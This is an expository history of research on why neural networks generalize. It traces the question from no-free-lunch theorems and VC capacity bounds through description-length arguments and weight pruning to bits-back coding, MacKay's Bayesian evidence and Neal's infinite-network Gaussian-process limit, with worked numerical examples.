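# The search for the inductive bias of neural networks: a history from description length to implicit bias

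## What an inductive bias is and where a neural network could get one

The inductive bias of a learning method is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the training data. Every method that makes predictions about new cases has one. The bias of neural networks is hard to identify. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, many of which would predict badly on new data, yet training tends to end at one that predicts well. Researchers have been looking for the reason since the late 1980s and have proposed different answers.

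### Networks, weights and training

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units, with no loops. Suppose the input is a small image of a handwritten digit, stored as 100 pixel brightnesses, and the network has to name the digit. Each unit in the middle layer (the "hidden" layer) multiplies every brightness by a number of its own, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ten output units, one per digit, then form their own weighted sums of the hidden units' outputs, and the largest of the ten is the network's answer. With input *x*, output number *j* is

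*y*ⱼ = Σₕ *v*ₕⱼ · max(0, *u*ₕ · *x*)

where the sum runs over the hidden units *h*. The multipliers *u* and *v* are the network's weights. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, worked with exactly this kind of network. It has *H*(*d* + *k*) weights for *H* hidden units, *d* inputs and *k* outputs, so 1,000 hidden units give the digit network 110,000 weights. Different weights make the same network compute a different function. Deeper networks have more hidden layers.

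Training is a search for weights that make the outputs agree with a set of labeled examples. A training loss expresses the disagreement as a single number, such as the average squared difference between the outputs and the correct answers. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all of them a short way downhill:

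*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) − ε∇*E*(*w*(*t*))

Here *E* is the loss, ∇*E* is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and ε sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slopes at each step from a small random batch of perhaps 100 examples. This takes much less computation than using every example, but it makes the weights' path noisy.

The goal of training is for a network to generalize, meaning to perform well on data that was not used in training. The generalization gap is test error minus training error. A network interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, and it is overparameterized when it has more weights than it needs to do so.

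### Why fitting the data is not enough

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and either reeks or doesn't. These three yes/no features make eight possible bowls, written 000 to 111, with the first digit standing for "hot". A rule labels each of the eight "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

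Suppose we have tried five bowls. The four cold ones (000, 001, 010, 011) were bad and the hot, dull, odorless one (100) was tasty. Eight of the 256 rules agree with all five results, and they differ only on the three bowls we have not tried:

| Untried bowl | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Rule 7 | Rule 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
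| 110 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 111 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

For each untried bowl, four rules predict "tasty" and four predict "not tasty". Rule 8 is "hot oatmeal is tasty". Rule 1 is "oatmeal is tasty only if it is hot, dull and odorless". Both are sensible, and they fit the five results equally well. Tasting more bowls would not solve the problem, because after seven bowls two rules would remain, and they would make opposite predictions about the eighth.

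Tom Mitchell made this argument in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner that considers every possible rule and rejects only those that conflict with the examples can do no more than repeat the labels it has seen. To label new cases it needs a bias, which Mitchell defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey of the subject). A learner biased toward rules that depend on few features will pick Rule 8, while one biased toward calling as few bowls tasty as possible will pick Rule 1.

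### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this kind of counting into a general result. A learning algorithm here is any fixed procedure that maps a training set to a rule. Its error is the fraction of yes/no predictions it gets wrong on inputs absent from the training set. Averaged over all possible true rules, with equal weight on each, this error is one half for every algorithm.

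Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out examples. Averaged in this way, it therefore does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst on them.

The proof is essentially the table above. If all 256 rules are equally likely, an untried bowl is equally likely to have either label whatever the other bowls tasted like, so the training data carry no information about it. Critics pointed this out early. In a 1995 paper cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues called the equal weighting "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

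The theorem therefore does not imply that all algorithms do equally well on real problems, and Wolpert has never thought it did. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that the theorems are a reason to assume a uniform distribution over problems. On his account, an algorithm's performance in practice depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it is used on. Mathematically, expected performance is an inner product of two vectors, one describing the algorithm and the other describing the world. People often miss his further warning that the non-uniformity of the real world is not enough to favor any particular algorithm, and that one also has to say how the world is not uniform.

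Sterkenburg and Grünwald think even this concedes too much to the uniform average, which in their view Wolpert never justified. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need this average. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This claim seems to us enough for studying neural networks. It means that an explanation of why networks generalize has to name both a preference in the learner and a property of the data that the preference suits.

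### The classical answer: limit the capacity

For a long time the standard preference was for small classes of rules. Suppose we allow only oatmeal rules that depend on at most one feature. There are eight: always tasty, always bad, and two for each feature. Only "hot oatmeal is tasty" agrees with the five bowls, so the learner can now predict the other three.

The agreement is also some evidence for the rule. If coin flips had decided the five labels, the eight rules could have matched at most eight of the 32 equally likely outcomes. If we allow all 256 rules, some rule is certain to fit, so a good fit is no evidence for it.

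Capacity is the general name for how rich a set of functions a learner can fit. The best-known measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For all 256 oatmeal rules it is 8. For the one-feature rules it is 3, since they can label the bowls 100, 010 and 001 in all eight ways but have too few members to do this for any four bowls. A standard theorem, which Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, reproduces, connects this number to the generalization gap. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *m* random examples, every function in a class of VC dimension *V* satisfies

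test error ≤ training error + √( [8*V* ln(2*em*/*V*) + 8 ln(4/δ)] / *m* )

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.13 for *V* = 10 and 0.36 for *V* = 100. At *V* = 1,000 it is 0.95, which is almost no guarantee.

This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. The bound limits the gap between training and test error, but it does not guarantee low training error. A small class fits the data only if it contains a function close to the true one, and that is an assumption about the world.

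A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so theorists focused on controlling network size. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. They proved that if a network with *W* weights fits enough examples well, it will almost certainly reach a target error rate ε on new ones, where "enough" is on the order of *W*/ε times a logarithmic factor. They also proved that for networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm given fewer than about *W*/ε examples will sometimes fail on some distributions of data. For 10% error, this means on the order of ten examples per weight. The second result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that smaller samples fail on real data.

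The same thinking produced the U-shaped curve in most machine-learning textbooks. As a model grows, test error first falls, because the model can represent more of the truth, and then rises, because the model starts to fit chance features of the sample. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) gave neural-network researchers the usual explanation in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They split the expected squared error into two parts, bias and variance. Bias, which has a narrower statistical meaning here than in "inductive bias", is the distance between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the predictions scatter from one training set to the next. Geman and his colleagues expected extra hidden units to lower the bias and raise the variance.

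Their experiments supported this only in part. In one, they trained networks with up to 15 hidden units on 100 points that a sine curve divided into two classes, and repeated this with many new training sets. The 15-unit network was best when the classes followed the curve exactly, but when the experimenters blurred the boundary at random, a single hidden unit was best, as the theory would suggest.

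But variance dipped in the largest networks trained on handwritten digits with a fifth of the pixels flipped. Geman and colleagues attributed this to convergence problems and early stopping. Neal re-examined their plot and found that variance fell over roughly the last two-thirds of it. The paper showed a clear U-shape for other methods, such as nearest-neighbor prediction, but its evidence for one in neural networks was weak. Neal also points out a logical problem with the argument from VC dimension. The VC bound is an upper limit, so a high VC dimension allows a large generalization gap but does not guarantee one.

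### Where else the bias could be

Neyshabur and colleagues later reported networks that kept improving on test data as they grew well past the size needed to fit the training data. If the number of weights does not keep a network from solutions that generalize poorly, something else must, and there are four obvious candidates. They are not mutually exclusive, and much of the later disagreement is about how much each contributes.

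One source of inductive bias is the architecture, the pattern of units and connections. A single threshold unit with three input bits can compute only 104 of the 256 possible rules, whatever its weights, and "tasty if an odd number of features are present" is not among them. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, which builds in the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Geman and colleagues thought that finding the right built-in biases was a more fundamental problem than learning. But the hard limits that architecture places on which functions a network can compute explain less as networks grow, since a wide enough network can approximate practically any function.

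An architecture that can represent every function may still represent some more often than others. For example, a threshold unit with a single input bit *x* that outputs "yes" when *wx* + *b* > 0 can represent all four functions of one bit. If *w* and *b* are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero, "always yes" and "always no" each have probability 3/8, while "copy the bit" and "reverse the bit" each have probability 1/8. If we then learn that the correct output for *x* = 0 is "no" and discard every weight setting that disagrees, three-quarters of the remaining settings, measured by probability, also output "no" for *x* = 1. This is an inductive bias, and it arises without any training algorithm. It is harmful if the correct function is "copy the bit". It is much harder to determine whether most weight settings that fit realistic data already generalize.

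The training algorithm is another possible source of inductive bias. When many weight settings fit the data equally well, the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights and how the algorithm updates them. Geman and colleagues noted this in passing, comparing it to fitting a polynomial with more coefficients than data points. Neyshabur and colleagues claimed, without measuring it, that the great majority of perfect fits in a large network would generalize terribly. They mainly suspected that optimization favored fits of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights. A preference that comes from the algorithm without anyone specifying it is called implicit bias.

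Finally, the designer can add a preference by hand, which is called explicit regularization. The most common form is weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, so that training trades some accuracy on the examples for smaller weights. Explicit regularization is the easiest of the four sources to study, because one can switch it off and see what changes.

Whether any of these biases is good or bad depends on the data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) proposed that real data have compressibility in common. Almost no random string has a description much shorter than itself, and fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets. For two standard collections of small photographs and most of the spreadsheet-style datasets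 they tried, the compressed labels were far shorter than a plain listing, even counting the bits needed to describe the network.

They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into "images" and trained convolutional networks on them. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks compressed well enough for the researchers to prove guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that one broad preference for simple functions can serve many unrelated tasks, and that even an architecture designed for pictures has it.

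Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued on theoretical grounds for a universal bias toward compressible problems. Wolpert objects that such arguments simply assume a particular distribution over problems. We think he is right as a point of logic, but his objection does not refute the empirical finding, and anyone can check whether a new dataset is compressible.

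## Simplicity as short description: coding arguments from 1987 to 1993

A learner that prefers rules with short descriptions is well suited to real data if those data are compressible. In the late 1980s, theorists proved guarantees for such learners, and neural-network researchers began to build the same preference into training.

### The Occam bound

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's Razor* that any fast method for finding nearly the shortest rule that fits the examples is also a fast method for learning to predict. The rule doesn't have to be the very shortest, which matters because finding that one is often computationally infeasible.

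The core of the argument is a count. Suppose a learner chooses from a list of |*H*| rules, and its choice labels all *m* random training examples correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error of at most ε on new examples, provided that

*m* ≥ (1/ε) · [ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)]

Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994) gives a short proof. A rule is bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The chance that at least one bad rule on the list labels all *m* examples correctly is therefore at most |*H*| · e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

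Description length affects the number of examples needed through |*H*|. A language that describes each rule in *b* bits can describe at most 2ᵇ rules, so ln |*H*| is at most 0.69*b*. For a rule of 1,000 bits, an error of 10% and 99% confidence, the learner needs (693 + 4.6)/0.1, or about 7,000 examples. The small digit network described earlier has 110,000 weights. At the usual 32 bits per weight, describing it takes 3.5 million bits, and the same formula gives about 24 million examples.

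The description may also grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. Li, Tromp and Vitányi state a version of the bound for this case in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*. For 10% error, it requires about 1,400 examples if the rule never exceeds 100 bits, and about 1.9 million if the rule may use up to 100√*m* bits, where *m* is the number of examples. The theorem gives no guarantee for a table that stores every example, because the table grows as fast as the data.

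The learner must fix its language before it sees the data, because otherwise it could give a one-bit name to whichever rule happened to fit. The theorem does not determine which language to choose, and a language that gives short names to the wrong rules will not help. Li and colleagues reduced the dependence on notation by measuring a rule by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For the problem of reassembling a DNA sequence from fragments, this lowered the bound on the number of fragments needed by a factor of about seven.

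They also proved a converse for many classes of rules, extending earlier work by Board and Pitt, so learning and compression are nearly equivalent in this theory. If a learner generalizes well, one can compress the labels of a sample by running the learner on part of it and listing its few mistakes on the rest as exceptions.

### Rissanen's principle

The bound above covers only rules that fit perfectly. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle drops that requirement. It says to choose the model that minimizes

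total bits = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data given the model

The second term comes from Shannon's coding theorem. If a model assigns probability *p* to an outcome, an ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits to encode it. A label takes 0.15 bits if the model gave it a 90% probability, and 3.3 bits if the model gave it 10%.

Suppose a 50-bit rule gets 2% of labels wrong and a 300-bit rule gets none wrong. With 1,000 examples, specifying which 20 labels the shorter rule gets wrong takes about 140 bits. That brings its total to about 190 bits, so the principle selects the shorter rule. With 10,000 examples, the corrections take about 1,400 bits, so the principle selects the longer rule. The two totals are equal at roughly 1,800 examples.

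In *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, Honkela and Valpola (2004) find the principle appealing but see no obvious reason why it should work, since the world is not simple. They suspect that simplicity helps because our knowledge is limited. The counting argument behind the Occam bound gives a firmer reason, which is that a short rule is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck.

### Fewer, smaller and more similar weights

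Neural-network researchers started with a crude measure of description length, the number of weights. Baum and Haussler considered a learner that starts with a large network and sets as many weights as it can to zero. They proved that the number of examples it needs depends mainly on how many nonzero weights remain, and only logarithmically on the network's original size. If the network starts with 10,000 connections, ten units remain, and the target error is 10%, not knowing in advance which connections to keep raises the logarithmic factor in their bound from about 8 to about 17. This roughly doubles the sample.

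Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, offered a way to choose the weights to delete. The obvious candidates are the smallest ones, but the loss can be very sensitive to a small weight. Le Cun and colleagues therefore estimated how much the training loss would rise if they set a weight *u* to zero. After training, the loss is near a minimum and its slope is close to zero, so the rise depends on the curvature *h*, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight:

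saliency = *h* · *u*² / 2

The formula ignores interactions between weights. The researchers accepted this because the full matrix of second derivatives for their network had about 6.5 million entries. They trained the network, deleted its weights with the lowest saliency, retrained it and repeated the cycle.

They tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits from zip codes, with 2,578 adjustable weights and about 9,300 training examples. They could delete about 1,500 of the weights (about 60%) with almost no change in training or test error. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, replied that the method often removes the wrong weights, and that using all the second derivatives allows even more deletions.

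This is good evidence that the network had more weights than it needed, but much weaker evidence that extra weights do harm. If they had been causing serious overfitting, deleting 60% of the network's weights should have lowered the test error noticeably. Le Cun and colleagues had also shrunk an earlier version of the network by a factor of four, and they reported only a slight gain in accuracy over the whole process.

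Weight decay shrinks weights instead of deleting them. In 1988, Hanson and Pratt used variants that shrink small weights disproportionately fast, so that many of them vanish. Le Cun and colleagues wrote that such schemes had significantly improved generalization on rather small problems, but complained that the schemes slowed training and needed fine-tuning to avoid "catastrophic effects".

Nowlan and Hinton (1992) encouraged weights to take similar values, a method called soft weight sharing. They modeled the weights as draws from a mixture of bell curves and adjusted the centers, widths and proportions of the curves during training. Training also pulled each weight toward a nearby center. A network whose weights take only a few distinct values has a short description. On some tasks suited to such networks, the method generalized considerably better than plain weight decay.

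### The sender, the receiver and the price of a weight

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, derived penalties of this kind from a communication problem. A sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of all the training cases, but a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender wants to communicate the correct outputs in as few bits as possible. They have agreed on a network architecture. The sender trains the network, then transmits its weights, followed by its error on each case. The receiver runs the network and adds the errors to its outputs to recover the correct outputs exactly.

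Real numbers have infinitely many digits, so the sender rounds each error to a fine tolerance *t*. If sender and receiver assume that the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, the coding theorem gives the cost of an error *e* (in natural-log units, or "nats", of 1.44 bits each):

−ln *t* + ln(σ√(2π)) + *e*²/(2σ²)

Only the last term depends on the error, so the cheapest network to transmit is the one with the smallest squared error. Suppose the sender codes the weights in the same way, using a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ_w. The part of the total that training can change is then

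(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) + (sum of squared weights)/(2σ_w²)

This is ordinary weight decay with penalty strength σ²/σ_w². Hinton and van Camp took the practical success of weight decay as support for the description-length approach, even in this crude form.

The crude form wastes bits because it sends every weight at the same precision. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 6.6 bits per weight. Some weights need that precision, but a network may work just as well if others are only roughly right. Researchers later pursued this idea under the name of flat minima.

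Hinton and van Camp therefore replaced each weight with a bell curve *Q*, which has its own mean and standard deviation. Training adjusts both. A wide curve means that the exact value hardly matters. Sender and receiver also agree beforehand on a curve *P*, the prior, for coding weights. It might seem that a noisy weight must cost more than a precise one, since it takes two numbers to describe. The "bits back" argument shows why it costs less:

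1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one precise value *w* from *Q*.
2. The sender transmits *w* using the prior, which costs −log *t* − log *P*(*w*), and then transmits the errors that the network makes with these precise weights.
3. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs and now has all the training data. By running the same learning algorithm as the sender, the receiver obtains the same *Q*.
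4. Knowing both *Q* and *w*, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used. There are −log *t* − log *Q*(*w*) of them.

Those random bits could have been another message, so they do not count toward the cost of the weight. The tolerance *t* appears in both amounts and cancels. What remains, on average, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two curves:

cost = average over *Q* of log [*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)]

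Honkela and Valpola trace the trick to a 1990 scheme by Chris Wallace. They also show that the total code length, including the errors, bounds the evidence, the quantity Bayesian statisticians use to compare models.

When *P* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *Q* has mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the cost in nats is

−ln *s* + (*s*² + μ² − 1)/2

Take a weight with mean 0.5 and suppose the sender rounds to one millionth:

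| Standard deviation of the weight | Bits sent | Bits returned | Net cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 6.1 |

Specifying a weight to within about 0.01 takes almost ten times as many bits as specifying it to within about 0.5. But noise in the weights makes the network's outputs vary, which raises the expected squared error. Training balances the number of bits against this error. For a network with a single hidden layer and linear outputs, Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected error from precomputed tables, without simulating the noise at every step.

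### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task with very little data, where controlling the information in the weights should help most. The network had to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. It had four hidden units and 521 weights, and they trained it on 105 molecules and tested it on 420. Their prior was an adaptive mixture of five bell curves, as in soft weight sharing. They ran the training five times and reported the run with the lowest total cost. Always guessing the average gives a relative error of 1.

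| Method | Relative error on the test set |
|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on training data | 0.317 |
| Network, noisy weights | 0.286 |
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, squared-weight penalty tuned on test data | 0.291 |

Some penalty was clearly essential, but the new penalty had only a small advantage. Linear regression came within 0.005 of its result, although only with a penalty tuned on the test data, which Hinton and van Camp called cheating when they did the same for the network. One dataset and five runs are not enough to establish a difference this small.

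A bigger difficulty was that the network with the shortest total description was useless. When the researchers counted the full description length of the weights from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and set the output to the average of the training answers. This network had a relative error of about 1, but its total description was shorter than that of the network in the table. To avoid it, they first counted only 5% of the weights' description length and raised that share in stages. Their good network was therefore one that the search reached before finding the true minimum of the total description length. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle, or at least for their way of describing weights.

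### Whether trained deep networks compress their data

Blier and Ollivier showed that trained networks can compress real labels before Goldblum and colleagues did. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), they measured this compression on two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. Both have ten classes, so a plain list of labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per image. The full list takes 199,000 bits for MNIST's 60,000 training images and 166,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000.

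Sending a million weights directly at 32 bits each takes about 200 times as many bits as sending the plain list of labels for CIFAR-10. Noisy weights and bits-back coding reduced the code length for CIFAR-10 to 89,000 bits, but the networks that gave the shortest codes classified fewer than 70% of the test images correctly.

Blier and Ollivier then tried prequential coding, which never transmits the weights. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels in full. Sender and receiver each train the same network on that batch with the same random seed, so they get identical weights. The sender codes the next batch using the network's predictions, and both retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. The labels took 4,100 bits for MNIST and 45,300 for CIFAR-10, or 2% and 27% of the length of the plain lists. The networks reached test accuracies of 99.5%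 and 93%.

It remains unclear why noisy weights did so much worse on the quantity they were meant to minimize. Independent bell curves may be too simple a description of the weights, or the optimization may not have reached the minimum.

The prequential codes are short because the network generalizes, so they do not explain why it generalizes. Each batch takes few bits to encode only if the network can predict its labels before seeing them. The code length is in effect a running total of the network's losses on new data as the training set grows. Blier and Ollivier also attribute the code's efficiency to generalization. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses the same code to measure how much a learner absorbs from a dataset, and defines the measure relative to a particular training algorithm.

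Other recent work has returned to codes that explicitly count the bits needed to describe the model. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops such codes for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. One version uses bits-back coding with an adjustable prior and also counts the bits needed to send the prior's settings, which Hinton and van Camp had ignored.

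Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, asked whether ordinary networks learn the same rules an ideal compressor would select. Their theory uses the same arithmetic as the example of the 50-bit and 300-bit rules, in which a more complex rule is worthwhile only when there are enough examples for it to save more bits on the data than it adds to the description of the rule. They built a task in which a network had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image could be a better clue, but using it required memorizing many arbitrary patterns.

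The theory predicts that networks will move from relying on color to relying on shape as the data grow, and in a second setting from shape to watermarks. Marty and colleagues report that trained networks followed this sequence. This is a more informative test than measuring total compression, because the predicted order could have been wrong. However, the task was partly artificial, and they estimated the rules' complexity by prequential coding, which already reflects how easily a learning algorithm can learn them.

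Even if the match holds more widely, it does not explain why networks behave this way. The usual training loss measures errors but not the number of bits in the weights, so a lookup table and a short rule that both fit every example perfectly have the same loss. Hinton and van Camp had to add a term for those bits, whereas Blier and Ollivier obtained their shortest codes from standard training methods, without explicitly seeking short codes. Those methods did include some explicit regularization, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Other training details also mattered. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 result came from a convolutional network trained on randomly altered copies of the images and with rescaled signals between layers, and the same basic design compressed the labels less well without these additions.

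## The Bayesian Occam's razor and Gaussian-process priors

In Bayesian statistics, a penalty like the one Hinton and van Camp added to the training loss follows from the rules of probability alone. Honkela and Valpola show that the bits-back code is shortest when its noisy weights follow the Bayesian posterior, and that its length is then minus the logarithm of the evidence.

### How the evidence penalizes flexibility

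A Bayesian model is a family of functions together with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights *w* that the modeler fixes before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that one particular setting of the weights gives to the data *D*. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which says how plausible each setting is once the data are in:

posterior(*w*) = likelihood(*w*) × prior(*w*) / evidence

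The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

P(*D* | model) = ∫ P(*D* | *w*) P(*w*) d*w*

The evidence is the same for every *w*, so anyone fitting a single model can ignore it, but it matters when comparing models. If two models were equally plausible before seeing the data, the ratio of their evidences is the ratio of their probabilities afterward.

In the oatmeal example, one model gives equal probability to all 256 rules, and another gives equal probability to only the eight that depend on at most one feature. Both contain a rule that fits all five bowls, so comparing their best fits doesn't favor either one. But the first model gives each of the 32 possible sets of five labels a probability of 1/32, while the second gives 1/8 to each of eight sets and zero to the other 24. The observed labels are among those eight, so the evidence favors the smaller model by four to one.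 If they had been among the other 24, they would have ruled out the smaller model.

David MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), worked out the same effect for models with continuous parameters, building on methods from the physicists Harold Jeffreys and Steve Gull. Suppose a model has one parameter, which could beforehand lie anywhere in a range of width Δ₀*w*, and the data narrow it to a peak of width Δ*w*. The integral is then roughly the height of the peak times its width:

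evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × (Δ*w* / Δ₀*w*)

The second term, the Occam factor, is the fraction of the model's original possibilities that survive the data, as one rule in eight did above.

Suppose a model fits a straight line through the origin. Its slope has a prior range of 10, and the data narrow it to within 0.1, so the model's Occam factor is 0.1/10, or 1/100. A second model adds a curvature term with the same prior and posterior ranges, so its Occam factor is 1/10,000. The curved model can never fit worse, because it includes the straight line, but the evidence favors it only if the extra term reduces the misfit (the sum of squared errors divided by the noise variance) enough to offset the smaller Occam factor. For Gaussian noise, reducing the misfit by *r* multiplies the likelihood by e^(*r*/2).

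| Reduction in misfit | Gain in best-fit likelihood | Evidence for curve relative to line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 times | 0.045 |
| 9.2 | 100 times | 1 |
| 15 | 1,800 times | 18 |

A bare count of parameters would miss something important here. A parameter that the data leave almost as uncertain as before has an Occam factor close to 1, so it costs almost nothing. MacKay, following Gull, measured this with an effective number of parameters,

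γ = Σₐ λₐ / (λₐ + α)

Here α is the strength of the prior, and λₐ is how strongly the data determine the weights in direction *a*. With α = 1 and three directions with λₐ = 100, 10 and 0.1, γ is about 2, because the data do little to determine the weights in the third direction.

MacKay demonstrated the method by fitting a smooth curve, built from 60 adjustable bumps, to noisy points. The evidence was highest at a prior strength of 2.5, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 5.0. The minima of the error on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, were spread more widely, because a finite test set is also noisy.

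The evidence alone is not enough to choose between models. MacKay discusses the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, due to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which predicts exactly the data that occurred and so has enormous evidence. MacKay answers that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which deserves a tiny prior probability.

### Evidence and test error in MacKay's networks

In a companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay applied the method to neural networks. The main test problem was to predict the position of a two-jointed robot arm from its joint angles. MacKay trained networks of different sizes from different starting points and compared the evidence for each solution with its error on new data.

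At first the evidence and test error did not agree well. The prior used the same weight-decay strength for every weight, although weights from the inputs, biases of hidden units and weights to the outputs play different roles and can have quite different natural sizes. When MacKay gave each group its own strength and used the evidence to set them all, the evidence and test error agreed much better. He concluded that the correlation is good "for learning models well matched to a problem".

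MacKay counted the initial failure in the method's favor because the disagreement had exposed a bad assumption. That is reasonable when building a model, but less satisfactory as an explanation of why networks generalize, because the test data helped to show which models were well matched. The experiments also used small networks, and the calculation approximated the posterior as a Gaussian peak around each solution.

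### Random networks become Gaussian processes

MacKay saw the evidence as a way to find the right model size. In the 1994 thesis *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Radford Neal (not the Neal who re-examined the bias-variance experiments) instead asked what happens to the prior as a network's hidden layer grows without limit.

Take a network with *H* hidden units and one output,

*f*(*x*) = *b* + Σₕ *v*ₕ φ(*u*ₕ · *x* + *a*ₕ)

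where φ is the nonlinearity, such as max(0, ·), and *a* and *b* are biases, constants added to the weighted sums. Draw every weight and bias independently from a Gaussian with mean zero. The output at any input is then a sum of *H* independent random terms with the same distribution, plus a bias. If each output weight *v*ₕ had variance 1, the typical size of this sum would grow like √*H*, so 10,000 units would give outputs ten times as large as 100 units. Neal therefore gave each output weight a variance of σ_v²/*H*. The central limit theorem then says that the output approaches a Gaussian with a fixed variance.

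The same theorem applies jointly to the outputs at several inputs. For any finite set of inputs, the outputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, and its covariance is

K(*x*, *x*′) = σ_b² + σ_v² · E[φ(*u* · *x* + *a*) φ(*u* · *x*′ + *a*)]

where σ_b² is the variance of the output bias and E is the average over one hidden unit's random incoming weights and bias. The function K, also called the kernel, says how similar the outputs at two inputs tend to be. It contains everything about the network that still matters in the limit.

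Neal had shown that the limit exists but had not, in general, given formulas for computing with it. In *Computing with Infinite Networks* (1996), Williams called Neal's argument "an existence proof" and worked out K for some common cases. Exact Bayesian prediction with an infinite network then required only linear algebra, with computing time that grows as the cube of the number of training examples.

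For φ = max(0, ·) with no biases, Cho and Saul derived a simple formula in 2009. When two inputs have the same length and are at an angle θ (in radians), the correlation between the network's outputs is

ρ(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

Suppose the network is given one noiseless example with output 1. The Bayesian prediction for a second input is then ρ, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²) times its value before the example.

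| Angle to the training input | Predicted output | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 1.00 |

This is an inductive bias in explicit form. Inputs that point in similar directions receive similar outputs, and the prediction fades toward the prior mean as the inputs diverge. With more examples, the prediction combines their outputs *t* as

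prediction at *x*\* = K(*x*\*, *D*) [K(*D*, *D*) + σ²I]⁻¹ *t*

where σ² is the variance of the noise, I is the identity matrix, and K(*D*, *D*) is the table of covariances between all pairs of training inputs.

Neal concluded that a Bayesian has no statistical reason to limit the size of a network, only a computational one. Real problems rarely involve functions that a network with only a few hidden units could represent, and with the scaled prior, adding units does not make the functions more erratic. A network with a million units has almost the same prior over functions as one with ten thousand. This does not contradict MacKay's razor, because the data barely constrain most of the extra weights, and unconstrained weights incur almost no penalty.

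The statistician Andrew Gelman took a similar view in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor*, a 2011 exchange with MacKay. MacKay defended the Occam factor, and Gelman replied that he almost always wished he were fitting a bigger model, and that bigger models need bigger prior distributions.

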